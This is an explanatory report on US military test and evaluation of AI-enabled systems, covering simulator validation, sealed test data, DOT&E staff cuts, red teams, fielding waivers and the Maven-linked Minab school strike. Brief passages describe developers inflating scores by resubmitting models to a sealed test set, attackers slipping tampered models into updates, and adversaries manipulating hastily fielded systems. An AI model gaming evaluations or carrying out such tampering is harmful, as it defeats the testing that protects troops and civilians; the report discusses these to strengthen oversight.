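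Someone therefore has to validate the simulation by checking that it matches reality well enough for its intended use. The best military example is the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Pentagon built for the F-35 fighter. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits that run software from the actual aircraft. To validate the environment, engineers repeated missions from F-35 flight tests in the simulator and compared the results. The Air Force's operational test center then accredited the simulator for the F-35's operational test, according to the Defense Science Board.

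But engineers can only repeat missions that somebody has flown, and the Pentagon wanted the simulator largely for battles too dense or too secret to stage outdoors. For those battles, engineers have to reason that the simulated physics still holds. That inference is fairly safe for a missile's flight but much less safe for a learned detector.

As a rough calculation, suppose testers stage 59 encounters at sea, rebuild each one in the simulator, and get the same result every time. By the zero-failure rule, the simulator and the sea could still disagree in up to 5 percent of encounters. Even if the detector then gets through a million simulated encounters without a miss, the testers can claim only that it misses fewer than about 5 percent of boats at sea. To claim fewer than one in a thousand this way, they would need 2,995 matched encounters, which is as many sea trials as they would need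 without the simulator.

Engineers can do better than this by comparing more than hits and misses. They might check, for instance, whether simulated spray scatters light as real spray does. This works if they know which measurements matter to the detector, but they have no dependable way to know that for learned models. The Defense Science Board found a similar weakness in digital testing generally, where simulations often fail to capture real-world effects accurately and engineers lack a structured way to track how uncertain the predictions are.

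Simulation also faces more ordinary obstacles. The simulated enemy has to resemble the real one, and DOT&E reported that recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. Simulation can also cost more than a physical test. When the Navy needed to know how the carrier *Ford* would withstand nearby explosions, the projected cost of a simulation-based assessment was about three times that of the physical test, so the Navy did the physical test. Federal law also does not count an assessment based exclusively on modeling or simulation as operational testing, so the patrol boat will have to be tested at sea however good the simulator gets.

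### Test data that developers never see

For tests of the detector alone, recorded footage can replace some of the time at sea. The most trustworthy option is a sealed test set. The government records boats with the camera that the ship will use, and people label the footage using position records. The footage stays on computers that the developers can't reach. When a new model arrives, government testers run it on the footage and send the developers only a score.

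A sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks the data. For example, a developer might submit 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 95 percent, for testing on 1,000 independent images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be a little over 96 percent by chance, so the developer will appear to have removed about a quarter of the errors without improving the model. Testers can limit the number of submissions, report only pass or fail, or retire old footage. Retiring footage is the safest option, but it means paying to collect and label more.

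The government must also have the right to use the footage. If a contractor collected it under a contract that didn't mention testing, the contractor may own it, or may have licensed it for one program only. The contractor will probably also have trained its model on the footage, so it can't serve as a sealed test set. The National Academies recommended that the Air Force offer standard contract options covering data rights, licenses and intellectual property, so that program offices don't each have to negotiate their own terms.

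Testers also need the model. A contractor that wants to keep it secret may offer to run the test itself, but then it would have to see the test images. A government computer that runs the model without letting anyone inspect it would protect both the model and the images. Program offices have to write this arrangement into the contract before they sign, because afterwards the contractor has little reason to agree. For the same reason, the Defense Science Board wanted contracts to require contractors to deliver digital tools and their own test results, which the government could use in independent testing.

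Even data that the government owns may be hard to use. The National Academies found that, with few exceptions, the Air Force did not track, curate or store data in forms that AI developers and testers could readily use. A new camera can also make an old test set unrepresentative of the images a detector will process. Test sets also need protection from outsiders, since an attacker who altered one could make a bad model pass.

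The software for running such tests is more developed. CDAO offers a set of tools called JATIC for testing AI models, and its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists image classification and object detection as the initial focus, which is almost exactly what the boat detector does. But JATIC only tests models, and CDAO named a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions as a key problem. A sealed set has the same limit once the software is steering the boat.

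### Which gaps would money close?

One way to sort these gaps is by whether they would remain if Congress paid for all the equipment testers want. The answers below are judgments, because no one has published the measurements that would settle them.

| Gap | Latest reported state | What would remain after the money |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments that record positions and onboard messages | DOT&E still asking in fiscal 2025 | Little, if contracts require the software to keep logs |
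| Fast target boats and uncrewed swarms | DOT&E still asking for swarms in fiscal 2025 | Knowing what the enemy will do |
| Airspace and GPS jamming | Still restricted | Most of it, because civil aviation needs the same sky |
| Ranges willing to host full autonomy | None, in the workshop's opinion in 2023 | Safety policy, and a sound way to bound what the system might do |
| A synthetic range for autonomy | DOT&E still asking in fiscal 2025 | Validating it for learned perception |
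| Sealed test data | Air Force data poorly organized in 2023 | Data rights and access to models |

The clearest facility shortages are of instruments and targets. The lack of a synthetic range also looks like a facility shortage, and building one would help engineers find faults early. But using its results as evidence for a fielding decision would soon raise the validation problem, which needs research.

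The restrictions on jamming and airspace exist for good reasons, but paying for more remote ranges could ease them. The refusal to host full autonomy may partly reflect the lack of a reliable way to show that a boat would stay inside its test area, as well as unwillingness. If safety staff had such a method, a cautious commander could approve the trial.

Funding rules can also keep a program away from a range that has everything it needs. Eglin's test commander called its funding model "pay to play", meaning that the programs that use the range pay for it. An urgent AI project may have to wait for money even when the range is available. A National Academies committee also heard that testing of one AI capability stalled because flight tests of its host aircraft were late. The committee proposed doing much of the AI testing before the software goes into the aircraft. This costs little and needs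 no new range, but it can't replace the final test of the whole system.

How much the missing methods matter depends on how fast the system changes. The Defense Science Board compared slow-changing target recognition with two faster cases. The makers of roadside bombs adapted quickly, so the military needed updates within days or hours. The board thought automated tests, with a human reviewing the results, could keep up. Electronic warfare software, the fastest case, changes its own behavior during a battle, too quickly for people to react. No range can test in advance every version it might become, so the board suggested testing fixed limits on its inputs and outputs and adding a warning for conditions outside its training.

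## Does the US military have enough testers?

The Pentagon has nearly 10,000 government staff working in test and evaluation, not counting contractors, according to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025). About 80 percent are civilians. The Air Force has the largest share, and engineers are the biggest occupational group, followed by mathematicians and statisticians.

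That total gives little indication of how many testers can evaluate AI. The Pentagon classifies its testers by occupation but not by specialty, so it has no category for AI testers. A mathematician included in the total may know neural networks well or may have spent twenty years working on the reliability of missile motors.

The total may also overstate the current number of testers. The Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about 10 percent in 2025, or more than 78,000 people, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). If testers left at the average rate, about 800 of the 8,000 civilian testers are gone. GAO found that the Pentagon had not consistently analyzed how such reductions affect its work.

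The Pentagon requires new testers to take about 40 hours of basic courses, and those in more demanding posts to take another 133. The course descriptions cover weapons purchasing, systems engineering, and test planning and reporting, but none mentions AI or machine learning. Testers don't need a bachelor's degree unless their occupation requires one.

To teach deeper skills, the Department of Defense is developing 17 specialist credentials, each made up of several courses and a final project or assessment. Their subjects include testing AI. But by July 2025 only one credential was complete, a 32-hour program in statistical test design. Testers could already take some of the courses for other credentials, as well as commercial online courses on AI.

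The statistics credential would help with the boat detector. It teaches testers to calculate how many runs they need and to vary conditions such as light and sea state systematically, so they can measure the effect of each in a modest number of runs. Testers then fit a statistical model to estimate performance in combinations of conditions they didn't test. With a learned detector, they also need to know when those estimates are unreliable.

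The Pentagon hasn't worked out how many testers it needs, so nobody can say how far 10,000 testers falls short. The workforce report lists a "thorough gap analysis" only among ideas for future consideration.

### The Pentagon's AI office

Around 2022, Jon Elliott, chief of test and evaluation at the new CDAO, told a Pentagon symposium that the military had always been short of testers. Elliott said that testers who also knew AI were especially hard to find because industry wanted them too.

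Harper reported in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* that Elliott saw two ways to get testers who understand AI. The Pentagon could hire AI specialists and teach them how the military tests, or it could teach its existing testers how neural networks work. The existing testers would have to unlearn some habits. Elliott's example was driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track to measure its reliability, which doesn't work for a vehicle that drives itself.

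CDAO has since lost many people, but it is unclear how many of them were testers. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Organizational Structure* (2025) shows an assurance branch under one of the office's deputy chiefs in February 2025. By that spring, the acting deputy chief in that post had left, along with several other senior officials and technical staff. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* quoted one official who called the organization "clearly in crisis". A CDAO spokesperson did not say how many staff had taken the government's offers to leave early.

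In August 2025, the deputy secretary of defense stopped overseeing CDAO directly and placed it under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called this "an effective demotion". Supporters said the move would bring AI research closer to deployment, while Jack Shanahan, who led CDAO's main predecessor, said it signaled to the force that AI wasn't a priority. CDAO's chief left that December (DefenseScoop, 2025), and the principal deputy became acting chief.

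The move could help with testing in one respect, because the research and engineering chief now oversees both the AI specialists and the official responsible for training standards across the tester workforce. Elliott's second remedy needs cooperation between the two, but it isn't clear from anything the Pentagon has published whether this has happened.

### The order to shrink DOT&E

DOT&E, by contrast, had experienced staff, but the Pentagon dismissed most of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts on May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

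The order limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Civilians losing their jobs would get notice within seven days, and all senior executives went on leave immediately. Contractor support would also end within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

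GAO audited the results. The table gives the authorized civilian positions from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
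| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites the same audit for a higher starting point of 126 civilian positions, of which DOT&E had filled 106. The table may leave out units that the reorganization abolished, but this is a guess. By the lower count, the order removed about two thirds of the positions, and the partial recovery brought the office back to about half its former size. By the higher count, the order removed about three quarters, and the recovery brought the office back to about a third.

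The recovery was also uneven. Cyber assessment regained almost all its positions, while land warfare regained one of the 15 it had lost. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that DOT&E had abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, that directorate would have been the most natural place for work on AI testing.

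Most of the savings must have come from contracts and other spending, because cutting 96 civilian positions would have saved only $24 million a year even if each had cost $250,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* put the number of contract staff affected at 100 to 200, which could exceed the number of civilian positions lost.

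Many of the contract staff came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied technical analysis and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. Its president told employees that the Pentagon had ended all of the institute's tasks for DOT&E, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. The remaining staff most needed the earlier results then, because they were taking over programs from colleagues who had left. At least some of the support later resumed, since GAO described the institute in June 2026 as providing analysis to DOT&E.

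### What the staff told the auditors

DOT&E assigns each weapon program to an action officer, who reviews the test plan and assesses the results. Action officers told GAO that after the cuts they had more programs, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. They named electronic warfare as one field where expertise was missing. They also said troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning weaknesses that no tester had recorded. Crews need that record to work around a weakness, for instance by posting an extra lookout when the detector is unreliable in haze.

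DOT&E's workload shrank too, but by less than its staff. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the cut that was about three programs for each civilian position in GAO's table, and with 45 positions it is nearly four. Had the list stayed at 265, it would be nearly six. (These ratios count administrative staff and ignore contractors and military officers, so they understate the loss of help from outside.)

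The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop in the list. According to Military Times, GAO found that some programs had finished testing, that others had merged or ended, and that DOT&E had decided some no longer needed oversight. A merger shortens the list without reducing the number of weapons that need checking. The decisions to end oversight are harder to interpret, because an office that has lost half its staff has a reason to decide that programs don't need oversight.

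The number of programs removed is also in dispute. According to *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025), from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Pentagon gave Congress a list of 251 programs in August 2025, and DOT&E took 94 of them off its website two days later. That would leave 157 rather than GAO's 173. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, say the removed programs are worth at least $74.5 billion.

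The action officers were describing their own working conditions, and people who have just lost colleagues may overstate the damage. GAO reported a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with problems that testers had missed, but no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, since such problems could take years to discover.

The audit also covered weapons in general and did not measure how well DOT&E can review AI. Still, if the office is short of expertise in electronic warfare, an established military field, it is unlikely to have plenty in machine learning.

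### How Congress responded

Congress responded to the cuts in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary of defense to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Lawmakers also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of that year's appropriations act. The Pentagon had not submitted it by May 2026, and DOT&E was still analyzing its workforce and workload in June. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E's director has enough authority over staffing, but it made no formal recommendations.

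By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts, but some of the reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary probably has copies. In an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts, arguing that the law requires an unclassified version.

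### Would a smaller DOT&E make weapons less safe?

The Army, Navy and Air Force run most tests with their own people and write the first evaluations. A former senior official told Defense One that shrinking DOT&E was therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*). The official thought changing the testing standards would be more serious, but the order to cut staff didn't appear to do that.

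Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the reorganization removed duplicated work, returned DOT&E to its legal role as an overseer, and placed more trust in the services, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary in the previous administration, partly agreed, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that trimming it "might make some sense". He valued DOT&E's work but also called it burdensome, and programs do need time to meet each demand for a revised test plan.

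The critics reply that the services need someone to check them. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said that program managers and manufacturers may not admit that a test was inadequate. He also doubted that the Air Force's own test center had enough influence to get problems fixed without DOT&E's reports to Congress.

The boat detector shows where a second opinion could matter. Suppose the Navy's test team reports 3,000 images without a miss. A reviewer who understands machine learning would ask how many sorties the images came from, and might conclude that they were worth only about 144 independent trials. A reviewer from another field might approve the result. Here the reviewer's expertise matters more than the size of the office, so moving officers onto unfamiliar programs could do as much harm as having fewer of them. (A camera that only raises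 alerts might not be on DOT&E's list in the first place.)

Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, pointed out that some of the office's work went beyond what the law explicitly assigns. For example, it promoted new testing technologies, which Zacharias said the military services lacked the people to do. Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate non-statutory functions immediately. If this work was also eliminated, the cut may slow the development of better ways to test AI, even if it does little harm to ordinary weapons tests.

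It is also uncertain whether having fewer overseers will speed up fielding. One former official told DefenseScoop that the cuts could slow programs down and tempt the services to take shortcuts, and questioned how they would affect testing of AI and autonomous systems. In a separate audit, GAO recommended involving testers earlier, when programs plan what to buy. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of that audit's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Early involvement takes testers' time, which is hard to find in an office that has just lost most of its staff.

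Some of the critics' predictions look too strong. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires, "especially the annual report", which ran to 498 pages for 2024. DOT&E published its next report in March 2026, although by then it had more than 30 civilian positions. Publishing a report doesn't show that the reviews behind it were as thorough as before.

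Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason for the cuts, but unnamed sources cited by Albon (2025) in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* said that DOT&E's plan to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile shield had helped trigger the order. If they are right, DOT&E became short of testers partly because of that plan, and training more testers would not have prevented the shortage.

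### Military cyber red teams

A cyber red team attacks the military's own networks and software as a hostile state would. It might attack the boat detector by trying to slip a tampered model into an over-the-air update. Painting a hull to fool the detector's camera takes different skills, so a certified cyber team may not be able to test a learned model.

DOT&E depends on red teams from the military services and has reported for years that there are too few. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* described a "continuing shortfall" of certified teams in fiscal 2017. Weapon programs wanted the teams for operational tests, military commands wanted them for their own assessments, and Congress had ordered another round of cyber assessments of weapons.

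In fiscal 2021, DOT&E funded red teams for 45 assessments of networks and missions, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The same year, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* described the teams as "stretched thin by high demand". They lacked the staff and resources to imitate the most capable states routinely. Two years later, DOT&E again called for more red team resources, this time because regional commands were making their exercises more realistic. The Indo-Pacific command was furthest along and had begun to turn its training exercises into rehearsals for actual missions.

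This looks more like a plain shortage of people than the other cases do. The method works well enough that commanders keep asking for it, and the shortage began long before the 2025 cuts. The size of the shortage is harder to judge, because the 45 assessments show only how much work the teams did. To measure unmet demand, DOT&E would need to count the requests that teams turned down. Newer public figures on the teams are scarce, and they are harder to find now that the annual reports have been removed.

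The most recent staffing figures are for DOT&E's own cyber assessment program, which fell from 10 civilian positions to 5 and was back to 9 by January 2026. The service teams that carry out attacks are staffed separately, so the recovery doesn't show that they have grown.

The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the secretary of defense to give Congress a formal certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. That may preserve existing teams, but it doesn't add any. Demand for them will probably keep rising as the military fields more learned systems, because every update sent to a ship gives an attacker another file to tamper with.

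## When testing falls short, does the military wait or field anyway?

In the US military, testers report their findings and other people decide how to act on them. For the boat detector, that decision belongs to the program's milestone decision authority, the official who approves each step from development to production. On large programs, this is usually the service's chief weapons buyer. If this official thinks there is too little evidence, they hold the detector back.

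The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and its counterparts in the other services can report that a system doesn't work, but they can't forbid anyone to field it. DOT&E has more legal power. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major program can't go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until it has completed operational testing under a plan that DOT&E approved. The secretary of defense and Congress must also have received a report with the director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat.

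The opinion doesn't have to be favorable, so a secretary may still order a weapon in large numbers after reading that it failed its test.

The law also restricts production more than use. If officials put a major program into operational use before the full production decision, the director only has to report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. This matters a lot for learned systems, because software costs almost nothing to copy. The Navy could load the detector onto every destroyer that has the right cameras without a production run.

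### Which tests can officials waive?

The law does not let anyone waive operational testing for the major programs it covers. A companion section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires realistic survivability and lethality testing before full production, but the secretary can waive full-scale tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

A program can also take a route where these rules don't automatically apply. In 2015 Congress created a "middle tier" of acquisition for prototypes that the services can field within five years and for mature products that can enter production within six months. It later added a separate route for software. Programs on these routes do not count as major programs by default, whatever they cost, but DOT&E can designate them for oversight. Its oversight list therefore has legal force, and when the office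 removed programs from the list in 2025, any that the law didn't otherwise cover no longer had to have an approved test plan.

Weapons that choose their own targets face a further check. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must each approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The research chief must also approve it at the first review, and the chief weapons buyer at the second. The officials at the second review must verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action against it, and showed that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended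 ways.

Many systems with a good deal of autonomy are exempt from the senior review. The table applies the directive to four uses of the boat detector. (The classifications are a reading of the text, not Pentagon rulings.)

| Use of the detector | Senior review | Directive's testing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steers an unarmed patrol boat | No | No |
| Points out boats to a sailor, who chooses which to fire on | No | Yes |
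| Fires on uncrewed attack boats to defend a crewed destroyer, while a sailor supervises | No | Yes |
| Lets an armed patrol boat find and fire on crewed boats by itself | Yes | Yes |

When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, which call for rigorous and realistic testing whatever route a program takes and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. But the rules call for "sufficient confidence" without setting any numbers, so a program office could argue that 59 clean runs are enough as easily as it could argue for 2,995.

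It is hard to tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no program had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The Pentagon later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

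### The orders to move faster

In November 2025 Hegseth reorganized weapons buying around speed of delivery and said he would accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk to troops. He went further in the AI strategy he signed in January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy requires CDAO to arrange for the latest AI models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not in statute.

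Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive even the testing rules that the deputy secretary's urgent-need waiver leaves in place. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish what it waives. It requires monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, along with measures of use and mission impact, but no measure of how well anyone tested a system.

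Thirty days is very little time for a test team with a queue. In the standard queueing model, the illustrative team that can complete 12 evaluations a year and receives 10 requests would finish only about 15 percent of them within 30 days. To finish 95 percent in time, it would need the capacity to complete about 46 a year, or one every eight days on average. A larger team might evaluate a chatbot that drafts memos that quickly, and the deadline will mostly affect uses like this at first. The team could also rerun recorded footage through a boat detector in eight days, but it couldn't test the detector in a full season's weather in that time.

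The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also required rigorous testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it called for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Both the methods and the range would add to evaluation capacity. The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

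Congress has been considering its own rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a detailed Senate draft and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. It was uncertain whether the Senate draft would become law.

Individual reviewers have faced the clearest pressure over counter-drone systems. In a September 2026 memo, Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Some of the memo's measures would save work without weakening any test. For example, a joint task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments so that each base doesn't have to start from scratch. The memo also calls for cutting software security approvals from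 months to days or weeks, but only for systems already tested and validated.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version, issued in November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Reviewers can still say no, but doing so now creates a record that their superiors will see. The reported instructions include no similar requirement for approvals based on weak evidence.

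### The case for speed

The military argument is that waiting also gets people killed. Drones have been flying over American bases without permission, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and a better-tested system arriving next year is little help to a base commander who has nothing to stop them now. Hegseth argued more generally in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also wants the military to send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt, which is an advantage against opponents who change tactics every few weeks.

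Whether the argument holds depends on the system. Suppose lookouts alone miss one attack boat in 10. With a working detector, the ship misses one in 50, but if the detector has a serious hidden flaw, the ship misses one in four because the crew has come to rely on the detector. On these invented figures, installing the detector at once means fewer missed boats on average as long as the chance of such a flaw is below about 35 percent.

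So fielding an imperfect system early can be the right decision. But the Navy has to know roughly how likely the flaw is, and a short test would help a great deal. If the ship and its crew would miss one boat in four, 11 staged attacks would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing the problem, provided that the flaw shows up in that day's conditions. Those attacks would take roughly a day on the range. The need for speed is a much better reason to run short, well-chosen tests before fielding and longer ones afterwards than to skip the first test.

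Mistakes can also slow a military down. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that an incident involving an autonomous weapon could lead allies to restrict American bases or overflights, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire and whether a 90-day deadline left enough time to analyze the risks.

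### Three programs with public test records

Few test records for weapons that use machine learning are public, and the best-documented cases involve automation that engineers mostly programmed by hand. Those cases show how the same kinds of officials decided what to do with test results, though not how learned systems perform.

The Remote Minehunting System, which the Navy had worked on since the 1990s, was an uncrewed, semi-submerged craft that towed a sonar to look for mines. The Navy required it to run 75 hours between failures, but in trials in 2015 it broke down far more often than that, and DOT&E's director warned the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer about it. The Navy stopped buying the craft in 2016. Testing worked as intended in this case, though late. The delay came from the craft's unreliability, and more testers would only have shown the problem sooner.

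The F-35 fighter is the clearest example of a missing test facility causing a delay. Operational testing began in December 2018, but the Joint Simulation Environment, the simulator pilots needed to test the jet in the densest battles, was not ready. Pilots completed the simulated missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than once planned.

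Yet very few F-35s waited for the production decision. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015, American F-35s flew their first combat strike in 2018, and Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 aircraft to the United States and its allies by the time of the decision. The law delayed formal approval, but the aircraft went to war on a partial test record, so the case is an example of both delay and fielding before the end of testing.

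During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries, which operated largely automatically under crew supervision, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

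The Army had the finding about Patriot but fielded the system without an adequate fix. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued nine years later, would probably not have required a senior review, because it exempts supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles and aircraft.

### Maven and the school at Minab

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. It is now a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. It combines imagery and intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff pass them to units that can strike. One set of test figures is public. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. American forces were already using Maven to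 help find targets in the Middle East.

Fielding a system anyway isn't necessarily reckless. An aid that finds 60 percent of the tanks can still be useful if people check its suggestions and keep looking for the tanks it misses. But those people are then a safeguard, so testers need to know how well people do both tasks when the suggestions come quickly.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. At that pace, a process that wrongly lists one target in a thousand would be expected to produce about one wrong strike a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need 2,995 independently checked targets without an error.

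On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The fullest account of the causes comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The officials listed AI as one of four causes, though the summary's headline makes it sound like the main one. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, identifies the AI system as Maven.

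Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That is compatible with much of the officials' account, because if a database still listed the school as a military site, software could have displayed the record correctly and still led people to the wrong building. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any, and said that a human makes the final decision.

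The official inquiry has moved slowly. In July, lawmakers demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said the investigation had been with a military command for months. Leaders had held off on ordering the standard intelligence review that would help establish what happened. By November 26, the Pentagon had still not released the findings, according to Newsweek.

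No public evidence ties the strike to missing evaluation. The reported staff cuts hit an office that works to protect civilians, and nobody has linked them to a shortage of testers. The most relevant finding is that staff relied too much on AI. An operational test could have measured this by planting out-of-date records among good ones and counting how many the staff caught at wartime speed. A test of the model alone might have missed the problem, because the fault may have been in the data and in how people used the output. If the Pentagon ran an operational test like this before the war, it either missed the weakness or found it and fielded the system anyway. If it didn't run one, the reason could be a lack of testers, time or interest. Each would need a different remedy, and the unreleased review may not settle which applies.

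Directive 3000.09 would probably not have required the senior review for Maven. A system that suggests targets for people to choose from is at most semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from the review but subject to the testing rules. If the Pentagon doesn't count it as part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply. Such a system can still do more harm than many weapons that fire by themselves if it suggests a thousand targets a day.

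### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, applies to military AI in general, not only to weapons, so it would cover a system like Maven whether or not it counts as a weapon. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer who is accountable for its responsible use of AI, and project teams must get approval from more senior people for riskier systems. Teams must also plan how to verify and validate a system over its whole life, including after it changes.

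The British system is weaker in one respect, because Britain has no real equivalent of DOT&E. JSP 936 is ministry policy, so ministers can change it or make exceptions without going to Parliament. In 2025 the government promised to build a "digital targeting web", which would use AI to link sensors and weapons, by 2027. There is too little public information on how the ministry has applied the policy to say whether it has delayed any system, but the 2027 deadline should be a fair test of it.

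### Mostly thin testing

On this evidence, a shortage of testing capacity leads more often to less thorough testing than to delay, at least in the United States. Delay happens mainly where a statute requires a test before a particular decision, as with the F-35, and even the F-35 was in use long before that decision. Most machine learning systems will probably reach the troops as software, through faster routes where the statute doesn't automatically apply. The leaders overseeing them have told reviewers to report delay as a risk.

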